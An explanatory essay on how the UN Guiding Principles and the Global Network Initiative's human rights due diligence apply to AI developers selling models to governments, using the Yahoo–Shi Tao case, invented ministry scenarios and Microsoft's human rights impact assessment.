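# Human rights due diligence as a model for AI developers' dealings with governments

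## What are the Guiding Principles and the Global Network Initiative?

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for harm to people's rights. Technology companies know it mainly through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the rules of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The 31 Guiding Principles apply to states and companies, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. The GNI, founded in 2008, brings together companies, civil society groups, investors and academics to deal with government pressure on free expression and privacy.

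The Guiding Principles and the Global Network Initiative matter to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments want those models. A ministry may want one to sort benefit claims, an army to summarise intercepted calls, a police force to search camera footage. Each would be a state customer, meaning a government body that buys or licenses a developer's AI. The developer can agree, agree with conditions, or refuse, and it will have to defend its answer to the government, to its own staff and to the people on whom the state uses the model. Developers usually have a usage policy, meaning published or contractual rules on what customers may do with their models. But somebody has to decide what those rules should allow, and whether a particular army is likely to follow them. Companies in other industries have faced such decisions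 for longer, and the Principles and the Initiative's rules contain much of what they worked out.

### How the Guiding Principles came about

The UN's first attempt at human rights rules for companies failed. An expert body under the old Commission on Human Rights drafted the Norms on Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises, which would have given companies the same range of duties directly under international law that states accept by treaty. Business groups and human rights groups fought over the draft, governments showed little interest, and the Commission declined to act on it. In 2005 the Commission asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a Special Representative to start again, and he chose John Ruggie, a political scientist.

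*Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, Ruggie's final report (2011), describes a first mandate that lasted only two years and was mainly meant to identify existing standards and practices. In 2008 he made a single recommendation, that the Human Rights Council support his "Protect, Respect and Remedy" framework. The Council welcomed it unanimously and gave him until June 2011 to turn it into practical advice. By January 2011 he had held 47 international consultations. Ten companies tested the due diligence provisions internally, and about 100 written submissions came in on the draft. The Council unanimously endorsed the finished text on 16 June 2011, as the campaign group Privacy International notes in its guide to the principles.

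Ruggie won that agreement partly by leaving international law unchanged. He wrote that the principles work out what existing standards imply for states and businesses, and create no new obligations in international law. This made the text acceptable to governments that did not want the Norms. It also means that a company does not break a treaty by ignoring the principles.

### The three parts

Under the first part, the state's duty to protect, governments must protect people from abuse by third parties, including companies, through legislation, regulation and the courts. Under Principle 6, they should also promote respect for human rights among the companies they trade with, for instance through the terms of contracts. Ruggie included no principle in this part for the opposite situation, in which a supplier is worried about what the government will do with the goods.

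The second part of the Guiding Principles sets out the corporate responsibility to respect human rights. Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm in which they are involved. This responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, even where the state neglects its own duties. It covers all internationally recognised rights, with the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour standards as the minimum. In armed conflict, companies should also respect international humanitarian law. In his commentary, Ruggie counts any state entity directly linked to a company's operations, products or services as a "business relationship". A developer's due diligence therefore covers an army that licenses its model.

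A later report to the UN Human Rights Council explained how this applies to technology. Companies must anticipate harm from the "end-use" of what they sell, because most of the harm from digital products appears only once they are in use. One of the report's examples is a state using a product for extrajudicial surveillance.

The third part concerns remedy. People whose rights a business has harmed need a way to obtain redress, such as compensation, an apology or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Ruggie puts state courts and complaint bodies at the base of the system and adds grievance procedures that companies run themselves. This is awkward when a company's customer is a state, because the government that did the harm may also control the courts where the victim would have to seek redress.

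Most of the later argument about AI relies on a few terms. Nearly all of them come from Ruggie, though escalation is more closely associated with the GNI's rules.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own act or omission brings about the harm. |
| Contribute | The company's act or omission helps another party to do the harm. |
| Directly linked | A customer or partner does the harm, the company's product, service or operations connect it to that harm, and the company has not contributed. |
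| Leverage | The company's ability to change the conduct of the party doing the harm. |
| Severity | How grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. |
| Human rights impact assessment | A formal study of how one product, market or relationship affects people's rights. Companies carry it out as part of due diligence. |
| Escalation | Passing a decision up to people with more authority, under rules fixed in advance. |

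A company's duties depend on how it is involved in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. A company that is only directly linked to harm should still try to prevent or mitigate it, though Ruggie concedes that the right course is harder to determine in that case.

### Legal standing

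The Guiding Principles are guidance, so nobody can sue a company simply for departing from them. Ruggie kept the responsibility to respect rights separate from legal liability, which he left largely to national law. Still, he called the responsibility a standard of expected conduct that exists over and above compliance with national law, so a company cannot meet it by pointing out that a sale was legal.

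Some national legislatures have since turned parts of the Guiding Principles into law. France imposed a duty of care on multinationals in 2017, and the German parliament passed a supply chain act in June 2021. Privacy International lists both among laws that build on them, along with a directive that the European Commission proposed in February 2022. Most countries also prohibit complicity in crime, and some let prosecutors charge companies with it. Ruggie advised companies to treat the risk of involvement in gross abuses as a legal compliance issue. He thought good due diligence would help a company defend itself but would not automatically clear it.

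### Yahoo and Shi Tao

The GNI arose from a more specific case. In April 2004 Shi Tao, a reporter for the Chinese publication *Contemporary Business News*, used his Yahoo email account to send a government directive to a pro-democracy website in the United States. The directive forbade journalists to cover the coming 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's Chinese office for information about the account, and the office supplied it. Shi was convicted in April 2005 and sentenced to ten years in prison (JURIST, *Yahoo! exec apologizes for giving Congress false information on China data handover*, 2007). He left prison in August 2013 (PEN America, *Shi Tao*).

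Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, wrongly told a congressional hearing in February 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation when it handed over the data. Yahoo's lawyers in China had a copy of the Bureau's written request, which referred to suspected "illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities", a charge that Chinese authorities commonly brought against dissidents. Callahan had to return in November 2007 with the chief executive, Jerry Yang. The transcript, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress* (2008), makes the failure look ordinary. The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, said that Yahoo's headquarters had no mechanism for reviewing such requests. A local office therefore handled the state security request, and the people who might have recognised the danger never looked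 at it.

Yang apologised to the families of the imprisoned dissidents. He and Callahan also argued that the company could not ask its employees in China to refuse a lawful government demand, according to JURIST's *Yahoo! defends China user data handover at US House hearing* (2007). This defence has some merit, because staff who refuse the security services run risks that executives in California do not. But those risks are a reason to decide beforehand what data to hold in a country and who answers the police, and Yahoo had decided neither carefully. A week after the hearing, the company settled a civil suit over the case on undisclosed terms, as Mark (2007) reported in *Yahoo Settles Jailed Chinese Journalist Lawsuit*.

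Yang told the committee that Yahoo had spent a year and a half discussing an industry code with other internet companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, in talks run by two non-profits, Business for Social Responsibility and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Several members of Congress doubted that a code would be enough. Christopher Smith of New Jersey said that a Yahoo code of conduct would be "cold comfort" to Shi's mother, who was in the room. He wanted a law, the Global Online Freedom Act, to bar American companies from giving identifying information to officials of countries like China unless the US Justice Department found a legitimate law enforcement purpose. Congress never enacted it, but the code went ahead, and the GNI launched in October 2008.

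### What the GNI covers, and who belongs

The Global Network Initiative's founding companies were Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, according to *Assessing Corporate Policies and Procedures to Protect Freedom of Expression* by Foley Hoag, a law firm that carried out some of the first assessments. Facebook joined later. In 2017 seven telecoms operators and equipment makers, including Vodafone, Orange and Nokia, joined at the same time. By the initiative's count, the seven had more than 1.5 billion customers between them. The initiative says it now has over 100 members, divided into companies, civil society organisations, investors and academics. Company representatives hold as many board seats as the other three groups combined. Some members, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop large AI models.

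The Global Network Initiative (GNI) deliberately limits *The GNI Principles* to freedom of expression and privacy. Member companies promise to respect and work to protect these rights for their users when a government makes demands that conflict with international standards. They also promise to keep their boards and senior officers informed and to build the principles into their decisions. *GNI Publishes Updates to the Core Commitments of our Membership* explains that the original text drew on Ruggie's 2008 framework and that GNI's board later revised it to cite the Guiding Principles by name.

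Under the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, a companion document that gives the practical detail, members carry out human rights due diligence, set clear instructions for escalation, keep records of government demands and have a sufficiently senior manager oversee the procedures for answering them. Yahoo seems to have lacked most of these measures in 2004. Members apply them in full where they have operational control. Elsewhere they need only use "best efforts" to get business partners to follow them. The distinction would have mattered to Yahoo, which had sold its Chinese business to Alibaba in 2005 for a stake of about 40 percent in the company and told Congress that it no longer controlled the day-to-day operations.

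Independent assessors examine each company every two to three years, and the GNI's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts, with improvement over time. This partly answers Smith's objection, since outsiders look at what the company did. But the test is lenient, and companies hold half the seats on the board that applies it.

### Demand and purchase

A government demand is an order or pressure from a government to hand over data, restrict content or service, or change a product. One example is Beijing's request to Yahoo, in which the police wanted data Yahoo already held and the person in danger was Yahoo's own user. A company in that position has to ask whether the demand is lawful, how narrowly it can be interpreted, and whether to contest it. The GNI built its procedure around those questions.

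A purchase works differently. Suppose an intelligence agency licenses a language model to translate and sort phone calls it has recorded itself. The agency is the user, and the people whose calls it reads may never have heard of the developer. Usually nobody compels the developer to sell, so there is no order to interpret narrowly or challenge in court. Like any seller, the developer can decide whether to supply the agency, on what terms, with what technical limits, and when to stop.

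The GNI's commitments fit such a sale poorly. Members owe their main duties to users, and the GNI defines a user as an individual using a publicly available electronic communications service. The person on the recorded call is not the developer's user by that definition. The commitments cover privacy, but not liberty or life, which are the rights at stake if the agency's analysis leads to a wrongful detention or an air strike. Members must also use their best efforts with partners, investments, suppliers, distributors and "other relevant related parties". Customers are not named, though a generous reading of the last phrase could include a state customer. The same guidelines give some support to a wider view, since they count risks to whole communities and instruct members to consider how people will use new products. A member could therefore examine a government sale under GNI rules, but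 it could also reasonably argue that the rules don't require it to.

The GNI has begun to address government purchases of AI. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from late 2025, sorts these interventions into five types and treats "procurement & usage" separately from binding law and informal pressure. It advises companies to conduct impact assessments in anticipation of government use, especially for high-risk functions such as facial recognition. It also acknowledges that some rights, such as freedom from discrimination, fall outside the GNI Principles, and suggests that companies should ideally assess them anyway. The Global Network Initiative's *News* lists a 2026 member call on due diligence for technology infrastructure in conflict settings. The brief and the call did not change members' formal commitments, which are still those in the Principles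 and Guidelines.

The Guiding Principles have no such gap, because they cover all human rights and apply to a state customer as they do to any other business relationship. Their weakness is that they are general. Ruggie wrote them for banks and mines as much as for software companies, and he warned that they were not a ready-made tool kit. They clearly apply to a developer considering a sale to an army but leave most of the method to the company, while the Global Network Initiative offers a detailed method designed for a different problem.

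Most disputed state uses of AI start as purchases, as did Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military and Anthropic's with the US Department of Defense. A purchase can also turn into a demand when a government that already has the product presses the developer to lift its restrictions, as happened to Anthropic. The developer then needs both the procedures for purchases and those for demands.

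## What should a developer find out before it sells to a state?

A developer with an offer from a ministry usually has time to investigate, which Yahoo's Beijing office lacked. Before anyone signs a contract, the developer can find out what the ministry wants the model for, whom the model might hurt and how badly. Principles 17 to 20 of the Guiding Principles describe how a company should do this. The following example illustrates them and is invented, as are all its figures.

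One government makes a developer two offers. Its interior ministry intercepts 500,000 phone calls a year from 4,000 people under surveillance, and wants a language model to transcribe and summarise them all. Its officers now have time to listen to one call in ten. The health ministry receives 2 million claims a year for sickness and disability benefits, and wants the same model to sort them into those to pay at once and those to stop for investigation.

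### The steps in Principles 17 to 20

Under Principle 17, a company should assess the harm it might be involved in, act on what it learns, track the results and tell outsiders how it is addressing the harm. In the UN's published commentary, Ruggie advised companies to start as early as possible, because contract terms can already raise or lower the risk. He also wanted them to look beyond risks to the company itself. Most large companies already ask whether a deal could bring lawsuits, bad press or resignations, but an interior ministry that abuses people quietly may cause the developer none of these.

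Principle 18 covers the assessment. Ruggie described its purpose as understanding "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". The company looks at the human rights situation before the sale, works out who might be affected, lists the standards that apply and projects how the sale could harm those people. For the interior ministry, the people who might be affected are the 4,000 under surveillance and everyone who phones them, perhaps 60,000 people in a year. For the health ministry, they are the claimants and the families who live on their benefits.

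The company should then consult the people it has identified. For the health ministry sale, it can fairly easily talk to claimants, disability groups and the caseworkers who know which forms people get wrong. For the interior ministry sale, consultation is close to impossible, because people under surveillance don't know about it and telling them would also wreck legitimate investigations. Ruggie suggested consulting independent experts and human rights defenders instead in such cases. Here that might mean defence lawyers, a journalists' union and people the ministry has detained before. They can describe past arrests but can't say who is on the list today, so consultation helps the developer least with the sale that could do the gravest harm.

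Under Principle 19, the company should act on its findings and give someone the authority and budget to do so. What it should do depends on how it is involved in the harm and how much leverage it has. The assessment may change nothing if a policy team writes it while the sales team earns a bonus for closing the deal. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, advises developers in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* to set criteria that flag high-risk sales, hold those sales until someone has investigated further, and include responsible conduct in the sales team's performance incentives.

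Under Principle 20, a company should check whether its action worked, using numbers, other evidence and feedback from the people affected. For the health ministry, a good indicator is the share of stopped claims that caseworkers or appeal bodies later release, broken down by language and disability. The interior ministry may classify all comparable data. Before signing, a developer should therefore negotiate access to the information it will need, because a ministry that already has the model has little reason to agree to more.

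Ruggie wanted companies to repeat the assessment before a new activity, before major changes, when conditions in the country shift, and periodically in between. The UN Human Rights Council report on technology companies, which draws on papers from the UN rights office's B-Tech project, puts the start of the assessment earlier, at the design of the product. The developer of a speech model would have to consider state customers when deciding whether to add a feature that recognises individual voices, before any ministry asks for it. The report also stresses that staff who lead on human rights need support from founders and executives.

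### Questions about the buyer, its laws and its record

The closest thing to a checklist for judging a government buyer is *U.S. Department of State Guidance on Implementing the 'UN Guiding Principles'* (2020), since the Guiding Principles don't contain one. This voluntary guidance is for American companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. *U.S. State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), an account by the law firm Ropes & Gray, divides the guidance into eight areas: the product, the buyer's record, the buyer's laws, the other parties to the deal, changes to the product, safeguards before the sale, safeguards after it, and public reporting.

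The scope includes products that a buyer can use to monitor people or analyse sensitive information about them, even if the seller never authorised that use. A model that summarises phone calls clearly qualifies, and one that reads disability claims probably does too.

The seller should ask whether the product can draw sensitive conclusions about identifiable people without modification, whether the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere, and whether governments have misused similar products. Ropes & Gray note that the review should also cover the record of the particular agency as well as that of the country. The seller should ask whether the agency has targeted journalists or minorities, and how it is connected to the security services. A hasty reviewer might ask about the security services for an interior ministry but not for a health ministry. The question matters there too,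 because a benefits database holds addresses, diagnoses and the names of relatives, which the police might want.

The questions about law concern interception, access to stored messages and independent oversight. Warning signs include secret or vague laws, a lack of independent courts, state control of the telephone networks and rules that force companies to store data inside the country. The State Department did not intend any one warning sign to end a deal. That seems right, because some, such as data storage rules, also exist in countries with reasonably good courts. The seller should also find out who else might use the product, such as a contractor or a second agency.

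Some of the recommended safeguards depend on decisions that are hard to reverse. A developer can remove capabilities before delivery, limit the product to an agreed purpose, or provide it through the cloud instead of installing it on the buyer's own machines. Cloud access lets the developer cut the buyer off later. An interior ministry will often want the product on its own machines for legitimate security reasons, and the developer has to decide how much control to give up.

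A developer cannot rely on an export licence to answer these questions, because a government may license a sale to a buyer with a known record of abuse. According to Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), the Bulgarian government licensed surveillance exports between 2018 and 2023 to countries that were likely to use them for repression. The buyers included authorities in Azerbaijan, whose surveillance of journalists and civil society was already known.

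The U.S. State Department does not seem to have formally withdrawn its 2020 guidance, but there is no sign that anyone there still applies it. A related document, the department's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* (2025), which presents human rights as a shared international language for due diligence, was on its website in January 2025. Layoffs that July included staff of the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor, which was responsible for the guidance, Defense One (2025) reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reorganisation plan also called for closing the bureau's office that had led on business and human rights, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The guidance recommended that companies ask the department and its embassies about a buyer's record, and a company might now struggle to get an answer. The questions in the guidance remain useful,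 but they concern only foreign governments, so they do not cover an American developer's sale to the Pentagon.

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, explains how the Guiding Principles apply to states and companies that buy AI without developing it, including how people harmed by a system can obtain remedy. It is written for buyers, but developers can ask their customers about the same issues. For example, a developer can ask a health ministry whether it has done its own assessment of the effects on people's rights, and where someone would go to complain about a wrong decision. A ministry that can't say where people would complain is not ready to sort 2 million claims by machine.

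### Severity and likelihood

All this will produce a longer list of possible harms than a company can deal with at once. Under Principle 24, the company should start with the most severe harms and those that could not be put right if it delayed.

Ruggie divides severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how far it can't be undone). A harm needs only one of these characteristics to count as severe. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide that the UN rights office prepared with him, counts compensation as undoing a harm only so far as it returns people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Paying arrears largely repairs the harm to a claimant whose benefit arrives a month late, but not if she lost her flat while she waited. The Business & Human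 Rights Resource Centre (2025), which tracks companies' conduct, calls the harm from surveillance technology "often irreparable" in a briefing for investors.

The United Nations guide also explains that international law does not rank human rights, so a company cannot simply put privacy above housing or the other way round. It has to set the order by how much harm people would suffer. Delay matters because it can turn a repairable harm into a permanent one. In the guide's example, a worker unfairly loses a job and, after a long wait, has to move away for other work, which makes it harder to give the job back. The company still has to deal with the lesser harms afterwards.

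Sources differ on how much likelihood should count. In ordinary risk management, a company weighs an event's severity together with its probability. The United Nations guide instead treats severity as the dominant factor, and low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm less priority. The OECD defines a harm's significance by both likelihood and severity. If one harm is rare but grave and another is common but mild, a developer should monitor both and respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. The UN Global Compact's *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights*, a short leaflet, also advises companies to rank risks by severity and likelihood, without saying which should prevail.

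The UN position makes sense when the customer is a state, because nobody has good statistics on how often ministries abuse language models, and a seller who wants the contract has an incentive to guess low. Taken literally, however, it would put almost any imaginable atrocity at the top of the list, since a state could use even a spreadsheet to organise arrests. A developer therefore has to consider likelihood at least as a threshold, to separate realistic dangers from merely conceivable ones. The best evidence is usually the record of past misuse. The OECD gives numerous reports of misuse of similar systems as an example of what makes a harm foreseeable.

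### Ranking the harms in the two sales

The example of the two ministries continues here with more invented figures. Of the 4,000 people under surveillance, 200 are journalists, lawyers and opposition activists. The developer's reviewers estimate a 10 percent chance each year that the ministry will use the summaries to detain them. One summary in 1,000, or 500 a year, also contains an error that makes an innocent call sound criminal. Officers who check the recordings catch 98 percent of these errors, and the remaining 10 each lead to the detention of an innocent person.

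The health ministry's model wrongly stops 1 percent of its 2 million claims, or 20,000. Caseworkers correct three quarters of these errors before a household loses a payment, which leaves 5,000 households without money they are entitled to. Of these, 4,500 have their payments restored with arrears within three months. The other 500 never appeal, or win too late to keep their home or their course of treatment. The ministry also holds claims from 30,000 migrant households, and the reviewers cannot agree on how likely it is to share those records with the police.

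| Harm | Gravity | People or households a year | Can anyone undo it? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry uses accurate summaries to detain critics | Prison, possibly torture | 200 | No | 10 percent |
| Interior ministry detains people because of wrong summaries | Days or months in a cell | 10 | Partly | Nearly certain |
| Officers read private calls that they previously had no time to hear | Loss of privacy | Up to 60,000 | No | Certain |
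| Household loses its benefit for up to three months | Debt and hardship | 4,500 | Mostly | Nearly certain |
| Household loses its benefit and does not recover | Eviction or missed treatment | 500 | No | Nearly certain |
| Health ministry gives migrants' records to the police | Detention or deportation | Up to 30,000 | Rarely | Disputed |

For the interior ministry, the detention of critics ranks first under the UN approach, wrongful detention through error second, and the loss of privacy third. The first place is fairly secure, but the other two could switch, because 60,000 people certainly lose some privacy and only 10 are jailed by mistake. The figure of 10 also depends on officers catching 98 percent of the errors. If busy officers begin to trust the summaries and catch only 90 percent, it rises to 50.

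A developer selling to the health ministry would normally give the 500 households that never recover priority over the 4,500 temporary losses. But if the ministry has handed records to the police before, the risk that it will do so again comes first. The totals also don't show who is harmed. Suppose a tenth of all claims come from speakers of a minority language, and 8,000 of the 20,000 wrongly stopped claims are theirs. The model then wrongly stops 4 percent of their claims and about 0.7 percent of everyone else's. A reviewer who looked only at the average would miss this discrimination.

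Comparing the two sales is harder. Multiplying the likelihood of harm by the number affected gives 20 detained critics a year for one sale and 5,000 lost benefits for the other. To put the interior ministry first on these figures, the developer would have to consider one detention more than 250 times as bad as one lost benefit. That ratio would fall to about 60 if the chance of abuse were 40 percent, or to 25 if the chance stayed at 10 percent and the developer counted only the households that never recover. Many people would accept any of these ratios when comparing torture with a late payment, but far fewer would when comparing a short detention with an eviction. A reviewer who follows the UN guide skips the multiplication and puts the critics first on severity alone, but still has to decide that 10 percent is a realistic danger and that prison is worse than homelessness.

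The developer should also find out what the model would change. The officers already listen to one call in ten. If they choose those calls carefully and are most interested in the critics, they may already be hearing the critics' calls. The model would then add little to the persecution but greatly reduce everyone else's privacy. If they choose more or less at random, the model could transform what they can do. The developer probably cannot find out how the officers choose calls without asking the ministry, and it has limited means of checking the answer.

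The table lists no benefits, but the interior ministry's system could have some. Officers who can read every lawfully intercepted call may find a kidnapped child sooner. The OECD lets developers consider a system's benefits when they decide how to reduce its risks. It does not settle the comparison between the ministries, though its examples closely match both. It illustrates grave harm with AI that monitors the movements and habits of a target group, and harm of wide scope with biased welfare recommendations that cancel aid for thousands of families.

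The developer can use even a debatable ranking to decide where to put its effort. The health ministry could avoid most of the harm from wrongly stopped claims by continuing to pay claimants until a caseworker has made a decision, a change the developer could propose in an afternoon. No similar workflow change would address the detention of critics, because that harm comes from what the ministry wants to do. The developer would have to find out who chooses the targets, which court reviews the warrants and whether that court ever refuses one.

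### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assess

A company that sells only telephone interception equipment knows roughly what its customers will do with it. The developer of a language model knows less, because the same model can transcribe a call, translate it, guess the speaker's politics and draft the arrest report. This makes some of the State Department's questions less useful. One asks whether the product can analyse sensitive information about individuals without modification. For a capable general-purpose model, the answer is yes whether the customer is a secret police force or a dental practice, so it doesn't distinguish one sale from another.

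In an OECD scenario, a company designs an AI system to monitor workers, including their mood and their complaints about the employer, and sells it to a firm with a record of illegal union busting, which uses it to dismiss organisers. In a second version, a university obtains the system for research but secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. The OECD holds the seller responsible for contributing to the harm in the first version but not in the second, because of the system's intended use and the customer's record. A general-purpose model has no comparably narrow intended use, so the assessment has to depend much more on who the customer is and what it says it will do.

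Customers can also change how they use a model without buying anything new. The health ministry could start using its model to look for "suspicious" households by writing a different instruction. The developer may also replace the model with a better one halfway through the contract, so that an assessment done in January no longer describes the product in use in June. Ruggie's advice to reassess before major changes still applies, but a developer that releases new models every few months would have to reassess almost constantly.

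The number of customers is another difficulty. The OECD points out that the developer of a general-purpose system might be linked to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships. Ruggie anticipated a version of this problem in the United Nations commentary to Principle 17, under which a company with too many clients to examine them all may identify the areas where the risk is greatest and start there. The OECD suggests a short questionnaire for every new system and a closer look at any that show signs of high risk. Its examples of high-risk uses include law enforcement and decisions to grant or revoke essential public services, so both ministries would get that closer look.

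Such a filter works only if the customer describes its plans honestly and the developer knows who the customer is. An interior ministry may buy access through a reseller, as part of a package for "document management". The OECD advises developers to train their sales partners and give them a way to report risks. That helps with careless resellers but does little when a reseller knows what the ministry wants and is willing to ignore it for the commission.

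### Measuring the risk by testing the model

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) tries to replace part of this guesswork with measurements by turning the concepts in the Guiding Principles into scores for a model's outputs. An evaluator first chooses a task in which the model could affect someone's rights, then defines a bad output and counts how many the model produces. The frequency of bad outputs stands for likelihood, the seriousness of each one for scale, and the groups it affects for scope. Finally, the evaluator considers what the numbers mean for each right.

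In one study, five models wrote headlines for 14 articles about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers varied the wording of the instruction and checked whether each headline corrected the claim. Overall, 18.5 percent did not, with rates ranging from 13.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. But when Claude failed to correct the claim, it was the most likely to mention the Haitians' ethnicity, which it did in 72.8 percent of those headlines. A single accuracy score would not have shown that the model with the lowest failure rate had failures that fell more heavily on the group the claim had targeted.

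The exact figures deserve some caution because Raman and colleagues labelled most of the headlines with a keyword program that agreed with human labels about 79 percent of the time, and the gap between the best and worst models was only 11 points. They also left remediability out of the measurements because it depends on the organisation using the model, where an editor can correct a bad headline, for instance. They considered it only at the final stage, as a matter of judgement.

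The developer could run this kind of test for the health ministry by putting old claims with known outcomes through the model and counting how many valid ones it stops in each language group. It could then replace the invented 4 percent and 0.7 percent with real figures before any claimant lost money. The developer would still have to estimate how many mistakes the caseworkers would catch.

For the interior ministry, the same test would miss the main danger, because tests on outputs show only how a model fails. It could usefully measure how often the model misunderstands a dialect and makes an innocent call sound criminal. But the gravest harm in the table comes from officers using accurate summaries to find critics, and a model with a better score would help them do that.

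A developer with thousands of customers might use a model for the first round of assessments. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reason about human rights law, using realistic scenarios that human rights lawyers and practitioners had checked. The pilot covered only the right to water. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored roughly 50 to 57 percent overall, and their answers varied considerably from one run to the next. Newer models may well do better, but on questions with fixed answers these three did worst at recognising that a violation had occurred, which a reviewer must do when reading an interior ministry's record.

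## How responsible is a developer for what a state does with its model?

Suppose the interior ministry in the invented example buys the model and jails a journalist over a phone call the model summarised. The ministry caused the harm, but the developer's obligations to the journalist depend on whether the developer contributed to that harm or is only directly linked to it. Companies and their critics often disagree about which applies.

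### What each kind of involvement requires

The three kinds of involvement come from Principle 13, and the duties to stop or reduce the harm come from Principle 19. According to the United Nations commentary, a company owes remedy under Principle 22 only if it caused or contributed to the harm.

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), gives an example of each kind of involvement for generative AI. BSR is the non-profit that helped run the talks that led to the GNI.

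| Involvement | BSR's example | What the company should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A security company builds an AI surveillance tool and uses it on dissidents. | Stop or prevent the harm. | Yes |
| Contribute | A supplier knowingly gives a developer large amounts of discriminatory training data. | Stop its own part and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm. | Yes |
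| Directly linked | Bad actors get past the robust safeguards of a general-purpose chatbot and create disinformation. | Use its leverage, and seek more if it has too little. | No, though it may help |

If the developer contributed to the journalist's detention, it should help put things right, perhaps by paying compensation or giving a court its records. If it is only directly linked to the detention, it should press the ministry to release her but does not have to provide a remedy itself. A company therefore has a financial reason to describe itself as only directly linked.

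A developer that sells to a state will rarely count as causing the harm, because BSR reserves that category for companies whose own acts or omissions are enough to produce it. The main dispute is over when a developer contributes to the harm. Contribution is separate from criminal complicity, which under most international case law requires a company to knowingly give practical help or encouragement that substantially affects the crime. A developer that should have known about an abuse, but didn't, might fail to meet the Guiding Principles without committing a crime.

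### Ruggie's continuum

The best account of the boundary between contributing to harm and being directly linked to it comes from a debate about banks. In January 2017, a group that included Barclays, UBS and Deutsche Bank published a paper on how the Guiding Principles apply to banks. The group argued that banks generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they treat their staff. On this view, a bank that lends to an abusive client is at most directly linked to the harm, and doesn't owe the client's victims a remedy.

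Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, rejected this reading. He wrote that contribution and direct linkage lie on a continuum, and that a company's place on it depends on factors such as how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were. The banks agreed that June to clarify their paper and issued a new version in December, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thun Group of Banks releases new Paper*.

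Ruggie gave the example of a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. He wrote that a bank that lends without a thorough investigation and strict conditions is contributing to any harm that follows, even though the loan isn't for a particular prison. Money has about as many uses as a product can have, so if a lender can contribute to abuse in a prison, a developer cannot rule out that it contributed to abuse just because its model has thousands of other uses.

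*Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) B-Tech project, applies similar factors to digital products. According to BSR's summary, a company may contribute to harm by customising a product in ways that make misuse more likely, supplying a component that proves critical to the harm, or using marketing that encourages harmful behaviour. It may also contribute through weak due diligence, for instance by never adopting a policy against certain foreseeable uses.

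Two developers could therefore sell the same model to the same ministry, with the same result, and only the careless one would have contributed to the harm. That gives companies a good reason to investigate. It also tempts them to compile a thick file and treat it as protection. But Ruggie's test concerns the quality of a company's efforts, so a file that changed nothing about the sale should not count for much.

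### The assessment of Microsoft's sales to police and immigration agencies

The most detailed public attempt to apply these ideas to an AI company began with a shareholder proposal at Microsoft. In June 2021, faith-based investors led by the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of nuns, filed a proposal asking the company to evaluate how well it followed its own human rights statement. They worried that its products helped government agencies abuse people, particularly Black, Indigenous and other non-white people. Microsoft employees had already protested against the company's work for the US Army and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

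Microsoft agreed that October to commission an independent review, and the investors withdrew their proposal. Bass (2021) reported in *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* that the investors expected the review to include about 16 active contracts with ICE and Customs and Border Protection.

Microsoft hired Foley Hoag, whose human rights lawyers had helped Ruggie draft the Guiding Principles. In *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies*, Smith, Hart and colleagues (2023) examined sales to US police forces and immigration agencies. They worked from March 2022 to April 2023 and interviewed more than fifty people, including representatives of 35 outside organisations and eleven senior Microsoft executives. They also spent three days at the company's headquarters. They relied on three former officials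 for the government's point of view.

The assessment left out two subjects that the investors cared about, military business and foreign customers. The shareholder proposal had expressly included military business, but Microsoft's executives said that including it would make the review too broad and that military products raised separate legal and technical questions. The assessors discussed this with roughly twenty civil society representatives, many of whom were disappointed. The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, which later became a major controversy, would have been excluded on both grounds.

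The assessors also read no individual contracts, including the 16 that the investors had in mind. Smith and colleagues explained that the contracts were confidential, numerous and all different. Those are real obstacles, but the assessors could have partly overcome them by reading a small sample in confidence. Without contracts, they could judge types of product but say little about what Microsoft had agreed to do for ICE. Ruggie wanted an assessment to identify specific effects on specific people, and this one was too general to do that.

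### Bridges, warehouses and detention camps

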